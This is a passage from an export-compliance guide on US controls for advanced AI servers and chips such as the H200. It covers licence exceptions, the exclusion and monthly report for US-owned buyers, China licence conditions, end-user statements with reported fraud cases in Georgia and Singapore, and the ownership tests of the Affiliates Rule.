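A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR to ship without applying to BIS if the shipment meets certain conditions. Few exceptions cover advanced computing items. If a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, BIS permits only the exceptions named in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii), wherever the company itself is located.

One of these, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), dates from the 2023 rule. It is for chips below the top tier, including some sold to China, and the exporter must notify BIS before shipping. The notification includes the chip's TPP, its performance density and a datasheet or similar document, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023). It also lists the parties, volume and value. NAC doesn't cover the H200, a 3A090.a chip designed for data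 centres.

The Remote Access Rule removed two exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance. Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which serves manufacturing supply chains, and several other exceptions remain available in some circumstances for the five countries. The data-centre control allows no exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise. An exporter whose compliance manual dates from 2025 should check every exception in it against the current text.

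If the answer is still unclear, the exporter can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a particular transaction needs a licence and whether BIS would probably grant one. A favourable opinion doesn't oblige BIS to issue the licence.

### The invented sale and a US-owned variant

Suppose the data-centre operator in the invented sale is Malaysian-owned and no party is on a list. In a variant, the end user is instead the Malaysian subsidiary of a US-headquartered cloud company.

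| Step | Malaysian-owned operator | Subsidiary of a US cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Licence needed since 19 November 2026 | No licence needed, if the exporter meets the reporting conditions |
| Headquarters | No added requirement | No added requirement |
| Listed parties | No match | No match |
| End use | Depends on the tenants | Depends on the tenants |
| Licence exception | None fits | None needed |
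| Authority for the shipment | A BIS licence | No licence required, with a monthly report |

A month earlier, the server maker could have shipped to the Malaysian-owned operator without a licence if its other checks had found no problems. Now it must apply for one, naming the distributor as purchaser and the operator as ultimate consignee and end user. If the distributor buys for stock instead, the export to Singapore also needs a licence, because Singapore is one of the five countries.

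The exclusion for US-owned companies is simpler, but an exporter could easily read it too broadly. According to National Law Review, it applies where the ultimate consignee "or" the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Read literally, this might cover a US-owned company that receives servers for a Malaysian user. BIS's own summary says the exclusion covers semiconductors "destined to companies headquartered in" the United States or with an ultimate parent there, which doesn't settle whether both parties must qualify. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious exporter would rely on the exclusion only if both do.

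The distributor doesn't have to be American, since it is neither the consignee nor the end user. But if it buys for stock without an identified customer, the exporter has no US end user to name and can't use the exclusion.

The exclusion also removes only the destination requirement. The 1,024 chips have a combined TPP of about 16.2 million, so this one order could exceed the data-centre threshold if the cloud company rented most of them to Chinese customers. The server maker would then need a licence if it knew of the plan, as it would for a Malaysian-owned operator.

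### The monthly report

The exclusion replaces BIS's approval before a shipment with a report after it. Whoever makes the export, re-export or transfer must file the report, according to Morrison Foerster. It is due by the first business day of the following month, which was 1 December for shipments in late November 2026 and will be 4 January 2027 for December's shipments. An exporter that ships servers on 30 December therefore has only a few days, over a holiday, to complete the report.

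National Law Review lists the fields. The table applies them to the US-owned variant.

| Field | Entry for the sale | Where the exporter should find it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | The server maker, the distributor and the cloud company's subsidiary | Order and invoice |
| Ultimate parent of each party | The US cloud company for its subsidiary, and the company at the top of each other party's group | Ownership record |
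| Ultimate destination | The data centre in Malaysia | End-user statement |
| Additional end users | Anyone else who will use the servers | End-user statement and customer list |
| ECCN with its paragraph | 4A090.a, or a ".z" code such as 5A992.z | Classification memo |
| Product name and SKU | The server's name and stock-keeping unit, the seller's code for that exact version | Bill of materials |
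| TPP | 15,832 for each chip | Classification memo |
| Quantity | 128 servers | Packing list |
| Transaction date | The date of the export | Shipping record |

Some of these entries require judgement. Under "additional end users", the exporter would be wise to list any tenant large enough for BIS to regard it as the primary remote end user. For TPP, the classification memo should give both the figure for one chip and the total for the eight chips in each server (126,656), so that whoever completes the report doesn't have to guess which figure a colleague used earlier.

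BIS publishes the filing instructions on its website and warns that they may change. The exporter should save a dated copy of the version it followed, along with the report and proof that it filed on time. The exclusion depends on meeting the reporting requirements, so on a strict reading a missed report could turn a lawful shipment into an unlicensed one. An exporter that discovers it missed a report should get legal advice before shipping under the exclusion again.

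### Applying to sell H200s to China

A sale to China needs a much larger application. Until January 2026 BIS applied a presumption of denial to advanced AI chips for China. Under a rule in force since 15 January, it reviews some applications case by case. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 meets both numerical limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and, according to Nvidia, a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

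The policy applies only to exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. Re-exports from other countries and sales to Chinese companies located elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Oddly, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. BIS can at least attach detailed conditions to the Shanghai sale, but the company might reasonably ask why it couldn't accept the same conditions in Malaysia.

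To qualify for case-by-case review, the applicant has to report how many units suppliers have shipped for use in the United States, and certify that exports won't delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users. The combined TPP of a product exported to China and Macau also can't exceed 50% of the combined TPP shipped to US customers, counted from the product's US launch to the date of the application. If US customers had received 100,000 H200s, the limit for China and Macau would be 50,000. The rule's text doesn't limit this count to the applicant's own sales, so a server maker would probably need figures from Nvidia, and a small reseller might never get them.

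The applicant must also obtain and submit to BIS a description of the Chinese consignee's procedures for checking its own customers. It must describe the physical security at the site and confirm that the chips aren't for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no Entity List party is involved in the sale or will have remote access. If the consignee rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the consignee won't pass model weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) to users the application doesn't disclose.

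A separate list names each intended remote user of rented computing power that is located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. For a Chinese cloud company, this could include most of its customers. The applicant has to get the names from the consignee or another party that knows them, and often cannot independently check whether the list is complete.

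The laboratory test is easier to verify because it takes place in the United States before every shipment. The laboratory chooses a representative sample and confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and built-in memory capacity don't exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be controlled by companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau, and must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave. If BIS withdraws its recognition of the laboratory, the exporter loses access to case-by-case review until it appoints another.

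Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must be shipped to the United States for testing before they are exported. Chips imported for testing would presumably face a 25% tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). The exporter should keep the import papers with the laboratory's certificate to match the batch that entered the country with the one that left.

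BIS expected the policy to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. This can't be a realistic estimate of the time needed to assemble supply data, tenant names and security descriptions from several companies.

BIS's news page lists no revision of the policy up to late July 2026, and BIS doesn't mention one in its summary of the Remote Access Rule. That rule may still affect the application, because the new control covers data centres "wherever located". A large Chinese data centre seems to need authority under § 744.24 as well, so the applicant should ask BIS to confirm that one licence covers both requirements.

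### Where to cite the authority

For a shipment from the United States, the exporter or its agent files an export declaration, called Electronic Export Information, through the Automated Export System, which the Census Bureau runs with US customs. The filing gives the ECCN and the authority for the shipment, which is a BIS licence number, the code for a licence exception or "NLR" ("no licence required"). The Census Bureau assigns a code to each exception. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the bureau introduced C67 for NAC shipments that require advance notification. In the US-owned variant, the authority would presumably be NLR, and the exporter should keep its reasoning and the monthly report with the filing.

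A later shipment between two foreign countries involves no such filing. If the Singapore distributor re-exports servers from stock to Malaysia, the US system will have no record linking that shipment to a licence unless someone reports it separately. The distributor therefore has to put the licence number in its own shipping record and should send a copy to the server maker.

The commercial invoice carries the destination control statement, a standard text in § 758.6 of the EAR. It tells the recipient that the US government controls the goods and has authorised them only for the country, consignee and end users named, and that selling or moving them elsewhere may need further permission. The EAR requires the ECCN next to this statement for some military goods, but not for AI servers. The full code is still worth adding, because the invoice may be the only export document the operator keeps.

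This statement doesn't replace the notice that the Remote Access Rule requires for unlicensed shipments to foreign data centres. The standard text has no warning about a later change in who uses the computing power, so the exporter must add one or send it separately.

A licence also limits quantity, so the exporter needs to keep a running balance. If a licence covers 128 servers and the first shipment contains 48, the record should show the date, the filing number, the 48 shipped and the 80 remaining. If a licence counts goods in units, the EAR allows no extra units, though the total value may exceed the licensed value by up to 25%. A replacement for a faulty server is another export and needs its own authority, even if the customer pays nothing.

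One person should control the balance remaining on a licence. If two sales offices both check a licence with 80 servers left and each then ships 50, together they will exceed the limit by 20.

### Errors that void a citation

Citing a genuine licence number doesn't authorise a shipment that differs from the one BIS approved. A common risk is a change of party after the licence arrives. For tax reasons, the operator might ask the server maker to deliver to a newly formed affiliate. The affiliate may have the same owners and staff, but a licence that doesn't name it doesn't authorise the delivery.

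A change of site can cause the same problem. Suppose the licence names one building, but the operator is short of power there and asks for half of the servers to go to another. This would breach a licence condition that ties the servers to the first address, even though moving hardware between the operator's own buildings may not count as a "transfer (in-country)" under the EAR if the user and use stay the same. The exporter should hold the shipment and ask BIS to amend or replace the licence.

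If H200s run short and the server maker substitutes a newer GPU, the model and TPP will no longer match the licence, even though the ECCN may stay the same. A licence for China also does not cover a shipment made before the exporter has the laboratory's certificate. The person releasing the goods should have the licence conditions as well as the licence number, to check that the conditions have been met.

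An exporter shipping without a licence might also cite the wrong authority, such as code C67 for a chip that NAC doesn't cover, or NLR for a Malaysian subsidiary whose US parent sold it to a foreign group the month before. A mistyped licence number is less serious because a valid authority exists, but the exporter must correct the filing. Otherwise the government's record will show the shipment under someone else's licence, or under none.

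### Permits from other governments

A US licence doesn't replace local permits. In July 2025, Malaysia announced a permit requirement for the export, transit and transhipment of US AI chips under its Strategic Trade Act 2010. Transhipment means transferring cargo from one carrier to another on the way to a third country. The company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the goods move. The permit wouldn't cover the arrival of servers that will stay in Malaysia, because those are imports.

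Malaysia may soon have better records of those imports. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If officials compare the disclosures with US filings and the operator has declared a different number from the 128 servers on the invoice, both companies could face questions.

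Singapore has its own permit system for strategic goods. ECCN 3A090 is a US entry, so the distributor can't assume that Singapore's list has an equivalent and should get a classification under Singapore law before the servers pass through. The operator in Malaysia should also plan for repairs, because sending a faulty H200 server back to the United States is an export from Malaysia, and the 30 days' notice could keep the machine out of service longer than the repair.

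## Obtaining and testing the end-user statement

The licence decision depends on facts about the buyer that the exporter can't observe, such as who will run the servers, in which building and for whom. An end-user statement is a signed declaration of those facts. Several documents have that or a similar name, so an exporter that asks a customer for "the end-user certificate" may get the wrong document.

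### Documents with similar names

| Document | When an AI server sale needs it | Who signs | What the signature means |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser (form BIS-711, or a letter with the same content) | If BIS asks for one in a particular licence application | A responsible official of each company | The facts are true, the signer will report changes, and it won't dispose of the goods in any other way |
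| China's End-User Statement | For most US licence applications for China worth more than $50,000 | An official of China's commerce ministry, who adds its seal | The ministry has recorded the end user and the stated use |
| EU end-use statement or UK end-user undertaking | If the exporter needs an individual licence from an EU country or the UK | The end user | The end user makes promises about use and re-export that the licensing authority will rely on |
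| Private end-user statement | Whenever the seller asks for one | The buyer, the end user or both | Whatever the seller has written into it |

Many sellers use form BIS-711 as a template, but few AI server sales legally need it. According to *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* in the US government's online federal regulations (eCFR), BIS requires the form by default only for certain major military equipment going to countries other than China. BIS can also request it for any other application, but unless it does, the server maker's application for Malaysia doesn't need one.

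The form is still a good guide to what a signature should commit the signer to. The signer must be a "responsible official" who personally knows the facts, can bind the company and controls what happens to the goods. The official can't delegate the signature to an agent or a junior employee. In the invented sale, the distributor (the purchaser) and the operator (the ultimate consignee) would either sign one form together or write separate letters. Nobody may correct a signed statement, so if it contains a mistake or the facts change, the signer has to prepare a new one.

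CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748*, a copy of the EAR's instructions for the statement, gives the required wording. The signer certifies that the facts are true to the best of its knowledge and that it knows of nothing inconsistent with them. The signer also acknowledges that a false statement or a concealed fact can lead to prison, a fine or exclusion from US exports, and that describing a re-export in the statement doesn't authorise it. For example, a distributor that writes that it will send the servers on to Malaysia still needs a licence that covers that re-export.

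One BIS-711 can support several licence applications if the exporter files the first within a year of signature and the rest within four years. Four years is too long for AI servers, because an operator could replace all its tenants in that time. A seller would do better to get a new statement for each order.

For a sale to China, the Chinese buyer has to obtain the End-User Statement from the commerce ministry. Any order of H200 servers would exceed the $50,000 threshold for requiring one. For replacement parts worth $75,000 or less, the exporter can use the US statement instead, according to the eCFR. The ministry's seal shows that the Chinese government knows about the purchase, but it doesn't show who will rent the computing power.

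The EU's dual-use regulation requires an end-use statement for individual export licences, although national authorities can waive it and have their own forms. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit asks for an end-user undertaking with applications for its standard individual licence. A server maker shipping from the United States needs neither document for its own export, but a German reseller might later need the EU statement to send the same servers out of the EU.

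No rule prescribes the wording of a private statement. In the variant where a US cloud company's subsidiary buys the servers, the exporter doesn't apply for a licence, but it still needs the facts for its monthly report. The EAR forbids making false statements to BIS through another person, so a buyer who lies in a private statement can violate US law if the lie ends up in the exporter's filing, even if the buyer never contacts BIS.

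### BIS's model from 2023

In 2023, BIS published a certification that sellers can adapt. It was written for sales of goods at high risk of diversion to Russia, under nine customs codes, to buyers outside a coalition of countries with similar controls on Russia. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the customer gives its name, address, website and role in the sale, says what it will do with the goods, and names the end user if that is someone else. The customer confirms that the goods need a licence for Russia or Belarus, and promises to comply with the EAR and pass the same duties on to its own buyers. It also rules out supplying the military, intelligence services or national police of those two countries, and any use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or in longer-range missiles and drones. A named representative signs the certification.

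BIS didn't write this certification for AI chips. One of the nine codes covers processors and so might include a bare GPU, but none is the code for computers. More seriously, the certification has no field for the installation site, the parent company or remote users, so the Malaysian operator could sign it truthfully and then rent every server to a Chinese company.

BIS filled most of these gaps in its May 2025 guidance on AI chips. The suggested certification keeps the main fields from 2023 and adds the customer's line of business, the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters or ultimate parent of both customer and end user. A cloud provider also attests that it isn't giving anyone access to the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other Country Group D:5 countries. That attestation is now too narrow because the new data-centre control applies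 whether or not the tenant trains a model. Sellers still using the 2025 wording should extend it to all remote use.

### What a sound statement contains

| Field | Entry for the invented sale | Why the seller needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal names | Registered name, company number, address, website, business and role of both the distributor and the operator | A trade name may match several companies in a register, or none |
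| Installation address | The building and hall in Malaysia, with the delivery address if it is different | An inspector needs a place to look, and an unknown address is a red flag |
| Quantity and model | 128 servers, with the part number, eight H200s in each and the full ECCN | Otherwise the buyer could use one statement for several orders |
| Use | Renting computing time to business customers, including for AI training | The end use can create a licence requirement by itself |
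| Resale and rental plans | The distributor will sell only to the operator, which will keep the servers and list its tenants in an annex | A later sale or a large new tenant may need BIS permission |
| Military and weapons exclusions | No military or military-intelligence use, and no use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles | Such uses can require a licence even for an unlisted buyer |
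| Headquarters and parent | The country of each company's headquarters and of its ultimate parent's headquarters | A Chinese parent would change the licence decision |
| Consent to checks | The seller, its auditor and US officials may visit the site and read serial numbers | A refusal after delivery would break a written promise |
| Signatory's authority | A director's name, title, telephone number, email address, signature and date, with the source of the authority to sign | The company can't easily disown the signature later |

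A buyer can answer the question about use truthfully and still mislead the seller. For example, an operator might write "for our own use" because its staff will run the servers, even though its tenants will do all the computing. The seller should therefore ask both what the operator will do with the machines and what its tenants will do with the computing power. The seller will need evidence beyond the statement to check the tenants' identities.

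A promise of "not for military use" also leaves gaps, because a civilian laboratory can work on weapons and an intelligence agency may not think of itself as military. BIS suggests specific exclusions for military-intelligence users and uses and for weapons of mass destruction. The seller should attach the EAR's definitions, because a data-centre manager in Malaysia probably hasn't read them and can't usefully promise to avoid a category without understanding it.

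The headquarters field records the buyer's claim about its ownership, which the seller must check against company records. An article on Mondaq advises exporters to add wording on the Affiliates Rule to their end-user certificates. This would be sensible for servers that may ship after the rule's suspension ends.

Neither of BIS's suggested certifications includes consent to checks. An operator might object that visitors could see its tenants' confidential information. The seller could accept an escorted visit limited to counting the machines and reading their serial numbers, which would show whether the servers are there. If an operator refuses even this, the seller should require it to explain why.

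The instructions for the US statement require the signer to disclose when it doesn't know an answer, and a private statement should require the same. If the distributor writes "unknown" where the form asks for the tenants' names, the seller knows to ask the operator. A blank could also mean that the distributor forgot or didn't want to answer.

### A weak statement for the invented sale

Suppose the server maker receives this letter on the distributor's letterhead:

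> To whom it may concern: We confirm that the AI servers you are supplying are for our customer's data centre in Malaysia, for general commercial use. We will not use them for military purposes. Our customer may relocate the equipment or provide access to it as business requires. We will comply with all applicable laws. Sales Manager.

It might look adequate to a busy sales team, but almost every phrase has a defect.

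| Wording | Defect |
|---|---|
| "To whom it may concern" | The distributor could send the same letter to any supplier |
| "the AI servers you are supplying" | There is no model, quantity or order number |
| "our customer's data centre in Malaysia" | The operator has no name and the site has no address |
| "general commercial use" | This would include renting every server to a Chinese company |
| "We will not use them for military purposes" | The promise binds only the distributor, which will never run the servers, and leaves out weapons work |
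| "may relocate the equipment or provide access to it" | The operator could move the servers to another country, or let anyone use them, without contradicting the letter |
| "all applicable laws" | The distributor may think that only Singapore's laws apply to it, so the letter should name the EAR |
| "Sales Manager" | There is no name, date or evidence of authority |

The letter also doesn't name either company's parents or include any consent to checks. The largest defect is that the operator hasn't signed anything. The server maker should send its own form directly to the operator, using contact details from a source other than the distributor.

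### Testing the statement against independent facts

The seller can first check that the names, quantities and addresses in the statement match the purchase order, licence application and shipping instructions in its own file. It then needs facts from sources the signer doesn't control. Letterhead doesn't count, because under the EAR's instructions preprinted details are not evidence of the signer's identity, the destination or the end use.

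A company register can confirm the operator's legal name, directors and date of incorporation. If the operator emails a copy of its business licence, the seller should look up the licence number in the register, because a copy is easy to alter. The seller can also call the operator, using a number obtained from the register or the building's owner, and ask whether the person named in the statement signed it. A map or street photograph may show that the "data centre" is a serviced office. BIS also advises exporters to look for smaller mismatches, such as a telephone number from a different country.

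A US criminal case shows how buyers may fake this evidence and how a check can expose the problem. In *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* (March 2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia alleges that three men used the names of Thai companies to buy servers for China. In October 2023 one of them, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a California hardware company for about $170 million. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

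During the compliance review, English asked the hardware company to add his two associates to an email thread. The company replied that one associate's business was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was included. The chip maker then tried to verify the Thai end user but couldn't, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a different Thai company and signed an End User Certification for that order too, but the second deal also failed. The defendants are presumed innocent.

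Checking the signature alone would have revealed little, because the man named on the certification had signed it. It would have been more useful to find out whether the Thai company knew about the order and why its own staff were absent from the discussion. Sellers should also keep past statements searchable by signatory, so they can ask for an explanation when one person signs for unrelated end users within months. According to prosecutors, when an associate said the seller wanted more details about English's company, customers and revenue, English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." If so, asking him for more company documents would probably have produced more forgeries.

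### When the statement and the facts disagree

The seller must stop and find the reason for a mismatch, but a mismatch doesn't prove fraud. For example, the statement might give a Chinese mobile number for the Malaysian operator's technical manager, who may have kept his number after changing jobs. The seller could call the operator's switchboard to confirm that he works there, record the explanation, and carry on with its other checks.

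A difference in quantity is harder to explain away. If the operator tells the server maker that it ordered 96 servers and the distributor's order is for 128, then 32 servers, with 256 GPUs, have no known end user. The distributor might say it will keep them in Singapore as spares. That could be true, but a licence for delivery to the operator wouldn't cover them. The seller would have to remove the 32 servers from the shipment or get authority for the new arrangement.

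The explanation should come with evidence, and the person who approves it shouldn't earn a commission on the sale. If the original statement was wrong, the signer should prepare a new one, and the seller should keep both. The seller must also avoid suggesting answers. An email telling the distributor which wording would "get this through compliance" could later be evidence that the seller helped to write a false statement. Form BIS-711 requires the signer to name any outsider who helped to prepare it, and it would be useful for a private form to require this too.

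BIS says a customer's refusal to sign may itself be a red flag. If the seller still has doubts after asking, another signature on the same claim won't resolve them. BIS's *Know your customer guidance* then leaves the seller the choice of giving up the sale or submitting all the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application.

### The Singapore server case

Prosecutors in Singapore have brought the main criminal case so far over what buyers told AI server suppliers about the end user. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, three officers of the Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro Computer and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. Police refer to "communications" with the suppliers, so some of the alleged lies may have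 been in emails instead of signed forms. CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips* reports that the early charges concerned assurances that the goods would go only to the authorised consignee or end users.

Li Ming, who controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that that company would hold the servers and lease them out. He also allegedly claimed to be its employee. A check on the signatory's authority might expose a lie of this kind.

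The table combines the police figures with those in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* and Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). "S$" means Singapore dollars, and S$1.29 is worth about US$1.

| Defendant | Charges | Alleged sums |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aperia's chief executive | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | S$3.2 million in criminal benefits in bank accounts, and S$38 million put towards a house worth S$55 million |
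| Jenny Lim, chief financial officer, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, head of sales | 8 of fraud and 1 of money laundering each | About S$1 million each in criminal benefits |
| Three Aperia companies | 8 of fraud in total | None stated |
| Li Ming | 2 of fraud, 3 of other offences | None stated |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud | None stated |
| Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that bought from Aperia | 41 of money laundering | 917 servers |
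| Superphi and NJ Global Financial, the two buyers | 6 and 35 of money laundering | The same 917 servers |

The 917 servers were worth more than US$100 million, according to *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, a report by Bulgaria's Fakti.bg based on CNA's coverage. Singapore's authorities say the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips but don't claim that every server did. The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the three suppliers of wrongdoing.

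Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual, and each laundering charge up to 10. The allegations remain unproven. Wei's lawyers said in July 2026 that he and the three Aperia companies would contest all the charges. Prosecutors added Shi and the two buyers on 13 November, and their cases return to court on 4 January 2027.

The case shows why an end-user statement is worth having even though it isn't proof of who the end user is. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so breaking the US chip rules isn't in itself an offence there, but deceiving a supplier is. The suppliers asked who the end user was, and prosecutors now say the answers they got were fraudulent. Shi, a later buyer who allegedly had reason to believe that the servers came from Aperia's fraud, also faces charges.

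The alleged lies continued for 15 months, and the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). There is no sign that a supplier's check of an end-user statement prompted the investigation. The sales went ahead, whatever Dell, Super Micro and Asus did to test the claims.

Singapore's police have met the same difficulty in a related investigation into Megaspeed, a cloud company. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. The police couldn't rely only on the companies' declarations, so they asked for records from the United States and other countries. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's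 former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. The investigation of the company and six other people continues.

A signature therefore makes it possible to punish a lie, but someone still has to prove where the goods went. The supplier may hold some of the evidence, and the ministry complains that Super Micro has given Singapore only limited cooperation. An exporter can prepare for a request for evidence by keeping the original statement, the related emails and the servers' serial numbers together. It should also get the buyer's written consent to share these records with investigators in any country where the servers were sold, delivered or installed.

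## Finding out who owns and controls the buyer

After checking the headquarters and parent company named in the end-user statement against company records, the exporter must work out their legal effect. This depends on the rule, so the same company can pass one ownership test and fail another.

### Four tests that give different answers

| Test | Question | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership by listed parties | Do parties on a government list together own 50% or more of the company? | The Affiliates Rule, suspended through 10 January 2027, and the Treasury Department's 50% rule, which is in force |
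| Headquarters | Where do the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters? | The advanced-chip rules |
| Control | Who can direct the company, whatever shares they hold? | A warning sign for BIS; a separate ground for restriction in British financial sanctions |
| Beneficial ownership | Which individuals ultimately own or control more than a set share? | Anti-money-laundering law, chiefly for banks and company registers |

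The headquarters test matters most for AI chips because BIS will usually refuse a licence if the buyer has a Chinese parent. The general definitions in Part 772 of the EAR do not appear to cover "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". This causes no difficulty in most corporate groups, where one company owns all the others and its head office is undisputed. But a company registered in Singapore might have all its senior managers in Shanghai. The exporter should record the registered office, where senior managers work, where the board meets and which company publishes the group's consolidated accounts. If any of these suggests that the headquarters is in a Country Group D:5 country, the safer course is to treat it as being there or ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

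The parent test seems to be written for buyers whose ultimate owner is a company. Suppose a Chinese group sells its Singapore subsidiary to a Chinese individual. A person has no headquarters, so the subsidiary may now count as its own ultimate parent, and the test's result would then depend on where its managers run it from.

Someone can also control a company with few shares or none, for example by appointing its directors or lending it most of its money. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the Affiliates Rule depends on ownership alone, so a listed party's board seats don't bring a company under it. BIS still treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag.

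Anti-money-laundering law focuses on individual owners and often uses a 25% ownership threshold, though Malaysia uses 20%. A buyer may offer the exporter the ownership certificate it prepared for its bank, but an accurate certificate can still omit owners on the Entity List. If five Entity List companies each own 10% of the buyer, none reaches 25%, but together they own half.

### How the Affiliates Rule counts shares

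Before September 2025, BIS applied an Entity List entry to the listed company and to any branch in the same country that was not "legally distinct" from it. The restrictions did not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. BIS argued in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that listed companies could avoid the restrictions by setting up new firms, which it then had to find and list one by one.

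According to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, BIS stopped adding companies to the Entity List after October 2025, while procurement networks kept moving to new intermediaries. Checking names against the list therefore finds fewer of the companies in these networks.

The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It applies to parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, and to people or companies under certain Treasury sanctions. The rule does not cover US companies or subsidiaries of companies on the Unverified List, which names parties that BIS could not verify.

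The exporter adds together the stakes of all listed owners. In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third, and their combined 50% brings the third company under the rule. If the third company owns 50% of a fourth, the fourth comes under the rule too. The exporter works through the ownership chart one level at a time, starting at the top.

Suppose two listed firms own 30% and 20% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the buyer. Together the listed firms own 50% of the holding company, so it counts as a restricted owner under the rule. Its whole 60% stake in the buyer then counts, so the buyer is restricted too. Multiplying the stakes (50% × 60% = 30%) would wrongly suggest that the buyer is unrestricted.

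If the second firm's stake is 19% instead, listed parties own only 49% of the holding company, so it is not a restricted owner and none of its 60% stake in the buyer counts. The buyer is then outside the rule, even though the listed firms' economic share of it has fallen only from 30% to 29.4%.

| Listed firms' stakes in the holding company | Holding company's stake in the buyer | First listed firm's direct stake in the buyer | Does the rule reach the buyer? |
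|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 60% | None | Yes |
| 30% and 19% | 60% | None | No, because listed parties own only 49% of the holding company |
| 30% and 20% | 40% | None | No, because the holding company owns too little of the buyer |
| 30% and 20% | 40% | 10% | Yes, because both stakes count |
| 30% and 19% | 40% | 10% | No, because only the direct 10% counts |

Even if a buyer is just below the threshold, the exporter should ask when the second firm cut its stake to 19%, who bought the 1% it sold, and whether the two firms have agreed to vote together.

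When the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest terms apply to the company they own. In BIS's example, supplying one owner requires a licence for every item under the EAR, with a presumption of denial, while supplying the other requires a licence for fewer items, with case-by-case review. The jointly owned company gets the first owner's terms, even if that owner holds the smaller stake. A licence exception open to only one of the owners can't be used to supply the company. Some Entity List entries have a footnote that extends US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods. This wider jurisdiction applies to goods supplied to the company if the listed owners' combined stakes reach 50% and at least one of those owners has such a footnote.

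The rule extends restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries but not to its parent. BIS still advises caution in dealing with the parent.

### The suspension and Red Flag 29

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS published it the next day (90 FR 47201). BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 (90 FR 50857) and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (91 FR 70789). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the new date to the trade truce between the United States and China. But the suspension covers listed parties from every country, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS issues one year suspension of new affiliates rule* notes.

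The rule was in force for six weeks, so the records for a shipment from October 2025 still have to satisfy it. BIS does not have to make a new decision for the rule to return. The first suspension ran through 9 November 2026, and the rule was due to return the next day. If the current suspension works the same way, the rule would return on 11 January 2027, though National Law Review gives 10 January. An exporter with servers due to leave that weekend should plan for the earlier date.

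Under Red Flag 29, which BIS created as part of the rule, an exporter that knows a foreign party to the sale has a listed owner must find out how much that owner holds. If it can't, it must get whatever licence the listed owner would need, unless an exception is available. An exporter that knows of no listed owner doesn't have this duty, but it is still liable for an unlicensed shipment if listed parties turn out to own half of the buyer.

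Law firms disagree about whether Red Flag 29 binds exporters during the suspension. Crowell & Moring write that the duty continues, while Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) describes both the licence requirements and the "related provisions" as suspended. The text of the first suspension supports Dechert. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS suspended the rule's amendments to parts 732, 734, 736, 744 and 748 of the EAR and said it was suspending all the changes the rule had made. Those changes include Red Flag 29, which the rule added to Supplement No. 3 to part 732. Crowell & Moring's own description of the latest extension also includes part 732, so Red Flag 29 is not binding at present.

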